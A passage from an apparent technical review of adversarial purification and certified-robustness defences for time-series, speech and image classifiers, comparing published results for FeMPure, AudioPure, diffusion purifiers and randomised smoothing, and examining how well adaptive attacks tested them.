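Abdu-Aguye evaluated FeMPure against several attacks under both threat models and reports that it outperformed adversarial training and multiple defences that work on the input or on features. This is better evidence than the grid and radio purifiers have. But the thesis abstract gives only the ranking, not the accuracies, so FeMPure could still lose much of its accuracy once the attacker knows about it. For example, a defence that drops from 80% to 30% would still rank first if its rivals dropped to 25%.

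The term "defence-aware" also covers attacks of very different quality. An attacker who knows that a repair module exists might train a substitute for it, or might compute exact gradients through the real one. Only the second attack would allow a fair comparison with adversarial training. Each rival purifier would also need its own adaptive attack, because perturbations computed through FeMPure would not take the rival's defence into account.

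The number and size of an attack's steps can matter as much as its gradient. In the 2023 detection study, Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar ran PGD for ten steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.1. If the random start shifts a measurement by −0.1 and the most harmful shift is +0.1, ten steps in the right direction bring the shift only to zero. On average, half the measurements would start too far from the more harmful limit to reach it. Those settings were meant to make the perturbations subtle and hard to detect, which suits a test of a detector. In a defence-aware test of FeMPure, the same settings would restrict the attack too much, and the result would overstate FeMPure's robustness.

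The thesis reports that FeMPure also did well at detecting attacks. A purifier can serve as a detector if the system measures how much it changes the features of each input, because clean features should pass through almost unaltered. An attacker who knows about the defence would then have to fool the classifier while keeping that change small.

### Whether FeMPure was the first

The 2023 grid study, which has "purification" in its title, put a diffusion purifier in front of a classifier of multichannel time series a year before FeMPure appeared. Abdu-Aguye's description of FeMPure as "the firstever purification-based defense for the timeseries domain" is therefore too broad. *INTARG* (2026), a paper on attacking time-series forecasts, also lists diffusion purification of power-system data among the defences for time-series models.

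The grid purifier fits any reasonable definition of purification. The 2021 sensor defence is a less clear-cut precedent because its classifier has to train on the rebuilt series, so a narrow definition could exclude it.

Researchers in this area may have missed each other's work. *On the Effects of Filtering Methods on Adversarial Timeseries Data* states that earlier defences for deep time-series classifiers had dealt only with detection. Its references include MagNet, a 2017 image defence that uses autoencoders, but not the 2021 sensor paper. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) also describes work on defences as relatively limited, and cites anomaly detection and a combination of adversarial training with selective classification, which leaves doubtful inputs unlabelled. The narrower claim that FeMPure was the first to purify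 the feature maps of a time-series classifier is more plausible.

### Changing the architecture

The last part of the thesis modifies the classifier itself instead of adding a repair module. Abdu-Aguye had observed that time-series networks are fragile even without an attack, which suggests that the weakness lies in the networks. He proposes two architectural causes and a structural modification for each. These modifications require neither adversarial examples nor changes to the training process.

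Abdu-Aguye reports that the modified networks were more robust under several threat models, including a "no-box" one, in which the attacker can neither inspect nor query the target model. Like the pre-trained radio classifier, these networks have no separate purifier that an attacker could overlook, although a structural change can still mask gradients.

The modified networks also had better certified robustness. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change the label, so it holds whatever the attacker knows. One common method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of a series with Gaussian noise added and takes the most frequent label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives that label with probability p, above one half, the label is safe against any perturbation with a 2-norm below

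σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.2, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 increases this radius from 0.17 to 0.26. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* raises p by combining classifiers that each see the series through a different fixed mask.

Such guarantees usually hold only for small perturbations. For a series of 150 points, a radius of 0.26 covers a change of about 0.02 at every point, a fifth of the usual UCR perturbation budget.

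## Sound: diffusion purifiers tested by attackers who know them

One second of recorded speech usually has 16,000 measurements, about a hundred times as many as a typical series in the UCR archive. Since 2023, several groups have put diffusion purifiers in front of speech classifiers and attacked the purifier and classifier together, which the grid and radio studies did not do. In two studies from 2026, attacks that took the purifier into account did far more damage than attacks that ignored it.

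### AudioPure and spoken digits

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AudioPure, a defence for networks that recognise spoken commands. Its purifier is DiffWave, an existing diffusion model that generates speech waveforms and has 200 noise levels. AudioPure adds noise up to level 3, then removes it in three steps that also add a little fresh noise. The classifier needs no retraining. The main test uses recordings of the digits zero to nine.

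The attacker may change each sample by at most 0.002, on a scale where full volume is 1. If DiffWave has the same noise schedule as a second model that Wu and colleagues trained, the noise at level 3 has a standard deviation of about 0.024, twelve times that limit. A second attack limits the 2-norm of the perturbation to 0.253, which equals 0.002 × √16,000, so it allows every perturbation that the first does, and more.

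Wu and colleagues computed gradients through the whole pipeline, using the adjoint method for the denoising steps. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The FAKEBOB attack only queries the system.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | PGD in 2-norm, 100 steps | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 21 |
| Low-pass filter | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Adversarial training | 100 | 86 | 71 | 65 | 92 |
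| AudioPure | 97 | 89 | 84 | 84 | 86 |

The low-pass filter and the four other simple filters in the study are useless against an attacker who knows about them. AudioPure scores 13 points higher than adversarial training under the longest PGD attack and 19 points higher under the 2-norm version of that attack, but 6 points lower under FAKEBOB.

The best amount of noise depends on the attack budget. At a budget of 0.002, accuracy under 10-step PGD was 94% with one noising step and 67% with ten. At 0.016, it was 0% with one noising step and 69% with five. AudioPure did less well on a second dataset of four spoken keywords, where accuracy was 91% on clean recordings and 61% under PGD with only ten steps.

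Other purifiers did worse than AudioPure on the digits. With Conv-TasNet, a conventional speech denoiser, accuracy was 1% under 70-step PGD and 41% after training on attacks against the whole pipeline. With a diffusion model that purified spectrograms instead of waveforms, accuracy was 49% under the longest 2-norm attack, compared with 84% for AudioPure.

### Doubts about the gradient

The main reason for caution is the adjoint method, which the flawed first tests of DiffPure also used. It reconstructs the intermediate signals by solving the denoising equation in the opposite direction. With only three coarse steps, the reconstructed signals may differ from those the purifier produced, which would make the gradient inaccurate. Ordinary backpropagation through three runs of the network would avoid this problem and should fit in memory.

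Wu and colleagues checked their attack in several ways. Accuracy stopped falling after about 70 PGD steps, and averaging over more random draws made little difference. With five noising steps, accuracy fell from 82% at a budget of 0.01 to zero at 0.05, as it should when the attacker has enough freedom. However, an attack with inaccurate gradients could also level off early and still succeed at large budgets. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 15 points and AudioPure's by only 5. AudioPure may be more robust, or the extra steps may have been less useful against it.

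They also trained a substitute network on the defended system's outputs and attacked that network. The defended system kept at least 94% accuracy, but this test is weaker than an attack that uses correct gradients through the real purifier.

### Predicting the noise in speaker verification

A speaker verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. It converts each recording into a list of numbers and accepts the pair if the similarity between the lists is above a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine speakers. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine speakers. Guessing gives an EER of 50%, and a higher EER means that impostors tend to score higher than genuine speakers.

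Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, tested purifiers on 4,000 pairs of recordings. Their main attack was the momentum version of BIM, run for 50 steps with a perturbation limit of 30, apparently on the 16-bit scale used for audio files, or about 0.0009 of full volume.

Bai and colleagues first tested whether AudioPure's robustness comes mainly from the noise it adds or from the denoising that follows. An attack on the verifier alone raised the EER from 1.25% to 69.35%. AudioPure with one noising step reduced it to 3.85%, and adding the same noise without denoising reduced it to 4.05%. They concluded that the noise provides most of the robustness and that a network could learn to supply better noise.

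Their predictor, PnP, produces a signal u(x) that depends on the recording x and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

n(x) = 0.7 · u(x) + √(1 − 0.7²) · ε

The diffusion-style version then forms the purified recording in the same way as a diffusion model's forward step:

x̂ = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · n(x)

About half of this "noise" is therefore a learned correction. To train it, Bai and colleagues computed attacks on one verifier in advance and kept the verifier's weights fixed. Let s be the verifier's similarity score and x̂′ the purified version of an attacked recording. The training loss is

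max(0, 0.9 − s(x, x̂)) + max(0, 0.9 − s(x, x̂′)) + a penalty on the size of the noise

It rewards the predictor for keeping both purified versions recognisable as the original speaker. Unlike AudioPure, the predictor must be trained on examples of attacks, but it runs faster because it has no denoising stage. Purification and verification together take 1.4% of a recording's duration, compared with 5% for AudioPure.

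The table gives EERs in per cent. In the last column, the attacker computes gradients through the purifier and verifier together.

| Defence | No attack | Attack on verifier alone | Attack on full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | 69.35 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 |
| AudioPure, one step | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 |
| PnP, added directly to the recording | 4.30 | 6.70 | 53.30 |
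| PnP, diffusion style, one step | 1.75 | 4.45 | 11.15 |
| PnP, diffusion style, two steps | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 |

The last column suggests that added noise doesn't provide most of AudioPure's protection. AudioPure's single step adds about as much noise as the plain-noise defence, and the two are almost equally good against an unaware attacker. But when the attacker knows about the defence, AudioPure's EER is a quarter of the plain-noise defence's. The denoising network must either remove some of the perturbation or make the attack harder to compute, and this experiment can't distinguish between these effects.

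The 9–11% rates are probably too low. Without any defence, extending the attack from 50 steps to 200 raised the EER from 69% to 81%, so 50 steps were not enough even for the easier target. Bai and colleagues don't mention averaging gradients over random draws (expectation over transformation, EOT). Momentum provides some averaging, but a test with EOT and 200 steps would be more convincing.

### Letting the detector choose the strength

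Purifiers face a different problem when they defend detectors of synthetic speech. The attacker perturbs a fake recording until the detector accepts it as genuine. Strong purification might remove the perturbation, but it can also erase the faint traces of synthesis that the detector needs to recognise the fake.

Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, therefore vary the strength for each recording v:

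1. Probe: purify v lightly to get v̂, and compute the gap d = s(v) − s(v̂), where s is the detector's score for genuine speech.
2. Gate: compare d with a threshold, μ + γσ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap on unattacked recordings, and γ is a setting.
3. Purify: if d exceeds the threshold, purify v strongly and classify the result. Otherwise, classify v unchanged.

The gate relies on adversarial perturbations being fragile. Light purification should barely change the score of an unperturbed recording, genuine or fake, but should sharply lower the score of a fake that passes only because of its perturbation.

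The purifier is an image diffusion model with 1,000 noise levels, which Kayhan and Yan fine-tuned on spectrograms of genuine and synthetic speech. They tested unaware attacks on 600 fake and 600 genuine recordings, and the adaptive attack on 120 of each. The adaptive attack used BPDA with the identity, 20 PGD steps and 8 random draws per step. Both attacks could change each sample by up to 0.005. AASIST and RawGAT-ST are detectors, and the figures are EERs in per cent.

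| Defence | AASIST, unaware | AASIST, adaptive | RawGAT-ST, unaware | RawGAT-ST, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.92 | 64.17 | 21.04 | 23.33 |
| Quantisation | 4.08 | 16.67 | 9.16 | 20.00 |
| Band-pass filter | 8.75 | 23.33 | 11.71 | 14.17 |
| Diffusion, fixed strength | 9.17 | 26.67 | 9.25 | 14.17 |
| Diffusion, gated strength | 4.25 | 25.00 | 4.33 | 13.33 |

The gated purifier's EER rose sixfold on AASIST and threefold on RawGAT-ST. On AASIST, quantisation, which rounds the samples, beat it by eight points. The most common point of failure was the gate, which flagged more than 90% of attacks made without knowledge of the defence but only about a third of the adaptive ones, whose gaps clustered just below the threshold.

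The test is small because the attack takes so long to compute. For AASIST, the probe takes 6 seconds per recording and strong purification another 42. An attack with twenty steps and eight draws per step runs the pipeline 160 times, which would take between 16 minutes and just over two hours per recording. At the upper end, attacking 120 recordings one at a time would take almost 11 days. The gated purifier's advantage over fixed-strength diffusion on AASIST, 25.00% against 26.67%, is a difference of only two recordings.

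### Whether these attacks were strong enough

The identity is a poor substitute for a purifier that changes its input this much. For AASIST, strong purification starts at level 280. With the usual noise schedule for such models, that step multiplies the spectrogram by about 0.67 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.74. In Wang and colleagues' image tests, attacks on such purifiers were much weaker with the identity than with a real gradient.

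The adaptive attack also had only 20 steps, whereas in the unaware test Kayhan and Yan needed 100 PGD steps to fool the undefended RawGAT-ST on 73% of recordings. They acknowledge that more steps or draws might weaken the defence further.

A better attack could ignore the strong purifier and look only for a perturbation that survives the light probe. If a fake scores well both before and after the probe, the gap between the scores stays small and the recording passes the gate without strong purification. Judging by the running times, the probe takes 40 to 60 denoising steps, compared with 280 to 300 for strong purification. An attacker could compute exact gradients through the probe, using checkpointing to save memory, and add a penalty for any gap above the threshold. The identity attack did neither, and about two-thirds of its perturbations still passed the gate.

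Of the three studies, Bai and colleagues' comes closest to a test with exact gradients, because their purifiers have few steps and the attack follows the whole pipeline. Their results suggest that a diffusion purifier can keep some of its benefit under such an attack, though much less than when the attacker is unaware of the purifier.

### Neural audio codecs

Bai and colleagues included three neural audio codecs in their tests with attackers unaware of the defence. DAC affected clean speech least, with an EER of 1.70%, but its EER was 18.85% under the 50-step attack. AcademiCodec had a lower EER under attack, at 8.65%, but a higher one on clean speech, at 5.35%. SpeechTokenizer had an EER of 2.50% on clean speech and 9.85% under attack. Plain random noise did better than all three codecs under the same attack, with an EER of 3.80%. Bai and colleagues did not test the codecs against adaptive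 attacks.

In speech recognition, Prescott and colleagues found codecs more useful against attacks that did not account for them. PGD with a budget of 0.001 raised Whisper's word error rate to 38.5%. Random noise with the same budget left the rate almost unchanged at 5.2%, so the increase under PGD came from the perturbation's design, not its size. The conventional codecs MP3 and Opus cut the rate under attack to between 19% and 20%, and the neural codecs DAC and Mimi cut it to 11.1% and 8.9%.

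Their adaptive tests are also relevant to the synthetic-speech study. They ran BPDA with the identity approximation, using 100 steps and eight draws, and in small trials they varied the numbers of steps and draws and the amount of added noise. None of this changed the overall pattern, but using a different gradient, computed from a soft choice of codewords, did. Spending more computation on Kayhan and Yan's attack might therefore help less than replacing its identity approximation.

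### Proving a safe radius

However strong an attack is, its failure can't rule out a better one. Randomised smoothing, in which a classifier f votes on many noisy copies of the input, offers a proof instead. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most frequent class and p_B that of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with a 2-norm below R can change the result, where

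R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

With two classes, this reduces to the simpler formula σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Take σ = 0.1, two classes and p_A = 0.9. Then p_B = 0.1, and

R = 0.05 × [1.282 − (−1.282)] ≈ 0.128

The proof considers the worst possible classifier. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The probability of class A falls fastest if a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates the classes, and even then it stays at or above

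Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.1 leaves class A with at least 61% of the copies. At length 0.128, the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so class A may lose its majority.

In practice, the system must estimate the probabilities from a sample and use a cautious lower bound for p_A. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) stresses that the individual predictions must be independent for the guarantee to hold. The sample size also limits the radius. If all 1,000 copies in a sample receive the same label, the 99.9% lower bound for p_A is 0.993, so R can't exceed about 2.5σ.

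### Adding a denoiser

An ordinary classifier usually gets a small radius because it is not robust to Gaussian noise, which makes p_A low, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains. Two remedies are to train the classifier on noisy data and to put a denoiser in front of it. The theorem applies to any f, so f can be the denoiser and classifier together, and the proof needs no assumption about how well the denoiser works. In the two-class example, if denoising raises p_A from 0.7 to 0.9, the radius grows from 0.052 to 0.128.

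A diffusion model suits this task because it was trained to remove Gaussian noise. Wu and colleagues find the noise level at which

√((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ) = σ

and multiply the noisy recording by √ᾱ, so that signal and noise have the proportions that the model met in training. For σ = 0.5, ᾱ is 0.8. The model then estimates the clean recording in one step, and the classifier labels it.

Certification of the spoken-digit system used 100,000 noisy copies per recording. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of recordings that the system labels correctly and for which the proven radius is at least that large. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for σ = 0.5.

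| 2-norm radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 30 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Classifier trained with noise | 49 | 39 | 33 | 14 | 3 |
| DiffWave before the classifier | 45 | 40 | 35 | 21 | 13 |

The denoiser helps most at large radii. At a radius of 0.25, almost exactly the budget of the earlier 2-norm attack, certified accuracy is 40%, whereas AudioPure kept 84% accuracy under attack. The two figures come from different versions of the defence, because certification used about twenty times as much noise. This noise alone reduced clean accuracy from 97% to 45%.

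Less noise might have given a better certificate for small perturbations, but Wu and colleagues tested only σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. With σ = 0.1, a radius of 0.25 requires p_A to exceed 99.4%. A good denoiser might achieve this, and 100,000 copies are enough to establish it. Certification is also slow. They measured about half a second per recording for one-step purification, so 100,000 copies would take 15 hours one at a time, although a graphics card can process many at once.

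### Certified radii on the UCR archive

Dong, Li and colleagues tried to raise p_A without a denoiser in *Boosting Certificate Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024). They trained one network on noisy series with a random tenth of the points set to zero. The system applies five fixed masks to each noisy copy, averages the network's five outputs and counts the resulting class as one vote. Averaging makes the outputs vary less between noisy copies, so more votes go to the same class. An ordinary ensemble does the same with five separately trained networks, which took about five times as long to train.

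The table shows average certified radii for InceptionTime at σ = 0.4, with clean accuracy in brackets. The last column is 0.1 × √T, the radius that would cover every perturbation of up to 0.1 per point, the usual UCR budget, in a series of T points.

| Dataset | One network | Five networks | One network, five masks | Radius for a budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChlorineConcentration | 0.243 (59.5%) | 0.361 (61.7%) | 0.532 (58.5%) | 1.29 |
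| CricketX | 0.814 (83.1%) | 0.862 (84.6%) | 0.862 (84.4%) | 1.73 |
| CBF | 0.979 (100.0%) | 0.981 (100.0%) | 0.978 (99.9%) | 1.13 |
| SyntheticControl | 0.902 (99.7%) | 0.912 (99.7%) | 0.808 (84.0%) | 0.77 |

Masking more than doubles the radius on ChlorineConcentration, the dataset most vulnerable to attack, but worsens results on SyntheticControl in both respects. It also lowers accuracy in most tests of a recurrent network, which Dong and colleagues attribute to recurrent networks' sensitivity to missing values.

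On easy datasets, plain smoothing can already cover the usual budget. With σ = 0.4, one network's average radius on SyntheticControl covers it. On CBF, σ = 0.8 gives an average radius of 1.58 and 99.7% accuracy. Some series have smaller radii, but for any series whose radius covers the budget, the guarantee holds against every attack within that budget.

More noise doesn't always produce useful robustness. On the three-class ChlorineConcentration problem with σ = 1.6, the average radius of a single network exceeds 3, but accuracy is 54.8%. A classifier that gave every series the same label would have an unlimited radius, so a large radius with low accuracy may mean that the output barely depends on the signal.

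Dong and colleagues also ran PGD in the 2-norm with σ = 0.4. On ChlorineConcentration, perturbations of length 0.25 succeeded 98% of the time against the undefended network, 55% against one smoothed network and 24% against the version with masks. At length 1.00, they succeeded 84% of the time against the masked version.

### Small shifts in time

The guarantee covers only perturbations that are small in the 2-norm. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, emphasises that smoothing certifies against additive changes. A delay of a few samples hardly alters what a recording means, but the delayed recording can be too far from the original in the 2-norm for the guarantee to cover it.

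Dynamic time warping (DTW) measures distance after matching each point with one slightly earlier or later in the other series. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance to certify anomaly detectors. The method adds noise to copies of the series, denoises them and takes a percentile of the detector's scores instead of a vote. This gives a safe 2-norm radius, which the method converts into a DTW radius. Under DTW-based attacks, it improved the F1 score by up to 18.7% over a conventional certificate.

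The conversion depends on how much the series varies. For each point, let Δ be the largest difference between it and any point within the permitted time shift. Let R be the 2-norm of all these differences and M the largest of them. If r is greater than R, the DTW radius is

√(M² + r² − R²) − M

and otherwise it is zero. This formula appears too generous. Suppose that a series has 100 points, each with Δ = 0.05, so that R = 0.5, and let r = 0.6. The formula gives a safe radius of 0.285. But the proof relies on a lower bound for DTW that counts only the part of each change beyond Δ. If an attacker moves every point by 0.06, the 2-norm already reaches 0.6, while the lower bound is only 0.1. The argument therefore supports a radius of r − R, or 0.1. Either version gives zero for most speech, because a waveform changes so much within a few milliseconds that R would far exceed r.

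## Image classifiers: what stronger attacks did to reconstruction defences

Most time-series purifiers adapt defences first built for image classifiers. Researchers have attacked the image versions since 2017, and their estimated accuracy has usually fallen as the attacks improved. No time-series purifier has been tested as often, so the image results are the best available guide to how time-series purifiers might perform under similar testing.

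### Autoencoders and generative networks

Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen introduced MagNet in 2017. It uses autoencoders to move an image back towards the set of normal images, and detectors to reject images that look abnormal. Meng and Chen reported that it withstood the strongest attacks of the time, as long as the attacker did not know its exact weights. Later that year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner trained autoencoders and computed perturbations that still worked after passing through them. These perturbations also defeated MagNet, and were only slightly larger than those needed without the defence.

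In 2018, Pouya Samangouei and colleagues proposed Defense-GAN, which uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) whose generator G turns a short code z into a realistic image. For an input image x, Defense-GAN searches for the code that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and gives G(z) to the classifier. They presented it as a defence against any attack, since the classifier receives only images that the generator can produce.

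Athalye and colleagues found that the generator could also produce images that fooled the classifier. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, and the defence would fail completely. The real search often ends at a different image, which gives some accidental protection, but their BPDA attack still succeeded on 45% of handwritten digits. PixelDefend, a purifier of the same period that moves pixels towards more probable values, kept only 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this kind of attack, according to *NADD*.

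### DiffPure's falling accuracy

Weili Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure in 2022. Like the grid purifier, it adds noise to the input and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, they reported 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarially trained networks of the same size score between 61% and 63% under that attack, so DiffPure appeared to outperform the standard defence.

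The original DiffPure evaluation used an adjoint method that only approximates the purifier's gradient. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim retested DiffPure using PGD with EOT and put its accuracy at 46.84%. The table shows estimates at the same budget, all collected by Liu and Wei except the BPDA figure, which comes from *NADD*.

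| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 81.45% |
| AutoAttack with adjoint gradients (original test) | 70.64% |
| PGD with EOT (Lee and Kim) | 46.84% |
| Retest in *ADBM* | 45.83% |
| Attacker also knows the random noise | 16.8% |

Clean accuracy was between about 86% and 90% throughout, so most of the decline comes from better attacks.

Collaert and colleagues ran a similar series of tests in a single study. DiffPure's accuracy was 89.99% on clean images and 89.10% under PGD computed on the classifier alone. It fell to 71.74% under BPDA and 40.64% under DiffHammer, which uses exact gradients of a shortened purifier. Testing only with attacks that ignore the defence, as the grid study did, would have suggested that DiffPure loses almost no accuracy under attack.

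*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) lists DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with EOT as 51.25%, compared with 64.95% to 66.01% for three adversarially trained networks. This is higher than Lee and Kim's figure, but the clean accuracy is also higher (91.41% compared with 90.07%), so the two tests may have used different purifier settings. With either figure, DiffPure is at least 13 points behind adversarial training.

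The ranking of defences can change when AutoAttack replaces PGD. In *NADD*, an adversarially trained network scores 64.95% under PGD and, as expected, less under AutoAttack, at 61.04%. DiffPure scores 46.84% under PGD but 63.06% under AutoAttack, probably because its random noise disrupts AutoAttack more than PGD with EOT.

Attacks that don't limit the change to each pixel can do even more damage. DiffBreak (2025) adds changes that vary gradually across the image and limits how different the result looks, as measured by a neural network. In Wesego and Rooshenas's test, which ran three trials of 64 images each, a version of DiffPure had 0.0% accuracy.

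### How much protection comes from randomness

Liu and Wei fixed the noise in their diffusion purifier to measure how much of its accuracy under attack depends on randomness. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD with EOT was 59.3%, of which 35.6 points came from randomness and 23.7 remained without it. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, accuracy was 59.0% at a budget of 4/255, and randomness accounted for half of it, or 29.5 points. The ImageNet attacks used BPDA, which is weak against diffusion purifiers, so the accuracy that remains without randomness may be lower than the 29.5% measured there.

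To explain the contribution of randomness, they compared the directions of perturbations using cosine similarity:

ρ = (δ₁ · δ₂) / (‖δ₁‖ ‖δ₂‖)

Perturbations computed for two different noise draws had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. With EOT, the similarity to the best attack on a particular draw rose to 0.17.

In their model, the classifier fails once the perturbation's component along one harmful direction exceeds a threshold. At a similarity of 0.17, that component is only 17% of the perturbation's length, so most of the perturbation budget is wasted. They tested the model on 1,000 images, without a purifier, by gradually turning a random perturbation of fixed length towards the harmful direction. For most images, accuracy dropped sharply at a certain angle, consistent with the model. An attack that combines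 many more noise draws might find a better direction and remove more of the protection.

### What compression contributes

Liu and Wei attribute the remaining protection to compression. With the same noise draws, they purified an image x and a slightly altered copy x + η, then compared the distance between the outputs with the distance between the inputs:

compression rate = ‖g(x + η) − g(x)‖ / ‖η‖

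At a rate of 0.231, a change of 8/255 is as strong as one of about 1.8/255 when it reaches the classifier. The table gives the rate and the accuracy against an attacker who knows the noise. DDPM, the original way of running a diffusion model, adds fresh noise at every backward step, unlike DDIM.

| Noising steps | DDPM rate | DDPM accuracy | DDIM rate | DDIM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 0.641 | 0.1% |
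| 20 | 0.420 | 1.0% | 0.499 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% | 0.364 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 0.281 | 10.9% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% | 0.241 | 15.6% |

Shrinking the signal in the forward process reduces the perturbation by at most about 10%. Most of the compression happens in the backward process, which moves each image towards more probable ones. If the data follow a Gaussian distribution, a step of size h multiplies a deviation from the mean by

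1 − h/σ²

where σ² is the variance of the data in that direction. With h = 0.01, the factor is 0.99 for a variance of 1 and 0.5 for a variance of 0.02. After five steps, 95% of the deviation remains in the first direction and 3% in the second. This explains why purifiers keep most changes that resemble real variation, including an attacker's.

### Purified images are not restored images

Compression pulls an attacked image towards the purified version of the original, not the original itself. Liu and Wei found that purification with DDPM increased the 2-norm distance from the original. It also increased the largest difference in any colour value from 0.031 to 0.316, on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

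They also compared whole sets of images. Purification made the attacked set statistically more like the clean set, but the settings that brought the two sets closest were not consistently the most robust. A purifier can therefore produce convincing images without giving much protection.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining individual pixels. They made five noisy versions of an image, each time randomly raising or lowering every colour value by 16/255. They purified each version ten times, averaged the results, and compared the average with the purified original. Some pixel values barely differed, which would indicate that the purifier had removed the change. More often, a value shifted in the same direction whether the noise had raised or lowered it, so the purifiers mostly redirected changes instead of reversing them.

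The pixels that remained sensitive overlapped across filters, JPEG compression and diffusion models. This helps explain why perturbations computed through DDIM worked against all eight purifiers in the same study, even though the attack used none of them. The choice of substitute still matters, because perturbations computed through DDIM succeeded against DiffPure on 63.6% of images, while those computed through a mean filter succeeded on only 7.4%.

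### Purifiers that search for a better image

Some newer purifiers start from the input and repeatedly adjust it to reduce a loss R, which is low for typical images:

z₀ = x

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η∇R(zₖ)

Here η is the step size. To attack the whole pipeline, the chain rule needs the derivative of every step:

I − η∇²R(zₖ)

I is the identity matrix and ∇²R contains the second derivatives of R. By default, PyTorch treats the inner gradient ∇R(zₖ) as a constant when the attack differentiates through the purifier. The second term then disappears, leaving only I, so for this update rule the supposedly exact attack becomes BPDA with the identity.

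CLIPure (2025) adjusts images using CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Its developers tested two versions on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, and reported accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0%. When Wesego and Rooshenas repeated the test at the same budget but kept the second derivatives, both versions had 0.0% accuracy.

### Newer purifiers under adaptive attack

The purifier in *NADD* adds much more noise than DiffPure does, then pulls the image back towards a random point near the input. It stops pulling before the final steps, because otherwise it would restore the perturbation along with the image. Without this early stop, accuracy under attack was close to zero. The purifier uses at most 38 noise levels, which is few enough to compute exact gradients.

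*PurSAMERE* avoids randomness by fixing its noise draws, which the attacker is allowed to know. It purifies an input by searching nearby for an image that a denoising model can reconstruct well. Its classifier also trains on purified images.

Wesego and Rooshenas' purifier, TARO, denoises the image at two noise levels. The high-noise estimate c is blurred but less sensitive to the perturbation, while the low-noise estimate f keeps more detail. TARO moves the image towards

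c + γ(f − c)

and repeats the process. The setting γ controls how much detail it restores. At γ = 0.5, accuracy was 82.28% on clean images and 73.56% under attack. Both rose at γ = 1.5, to 93.09% and 87.04%. At γ = 3, clean accuracy was still 91.46%, but accuracy under attack had fallen to 55.79%.

All results in the table are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with classifiers of the same size.

| Defence | Clean | Under attack | Attack |
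|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, three networks | 87.5–88.6% | 65.0–66.0% | PGD |
| *NADD* | 90.22% | 59.52% | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws, exact gradients, 512 images |
| *PurSAMERE* | 85.68% | 69.08% | BPDA with the identity, 20 steps, known noise |
| TARO | 93.41% | 88.27% | PGD, 20 steps, 20 draws, approximate gradients |
| TARO | 90.62% | 71.09% | AutoAttack with EOT, gradients through every step, 128 images |

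The high-noise purifier was tested the most convincingly, and it remains at least five points behind adversarial training. Testing it again with known noise would show how much of its 59.52% depends on randomness.

The 69.08% accuracy reported in *PurSAMERE* already accounts for known noise, but the attack replaced a 232-step search with the identity. Using 200 attack steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy only to 67.9%, on a sample of 1,000 images. This is weak evidence of robustness, because extra steps may do little when the gradient is wrong. An attack using exact gradients, including second derivatives, would be a much better test.

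TARO's 88.27% looks too high, given the 17-point drop when the attack followed every purification step. The lower figure is also uncertain, because the test used only 128 images, giving a standard error of about four points, and AutoAttack may be less effective against TARO's random noise. The AutoAttack test is not always harder than PGD: Score-Opt, an older search-based purifier, scored 74.22% under the AutoAttack test but 64.96% under PGD. A TARO variant that also learns what perturbations look like kept 87.50%. If that result holds under stronger attacks, the variant would be well ahead of adversarial training, though it needs examples of attacks to train on.

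### What carries over to time series

The chain rule applies to any input, so attacks on time-series purifiers also need gradients through the purifier. These include second derivatives if the purifier itself uses gradients to optimise the signal.

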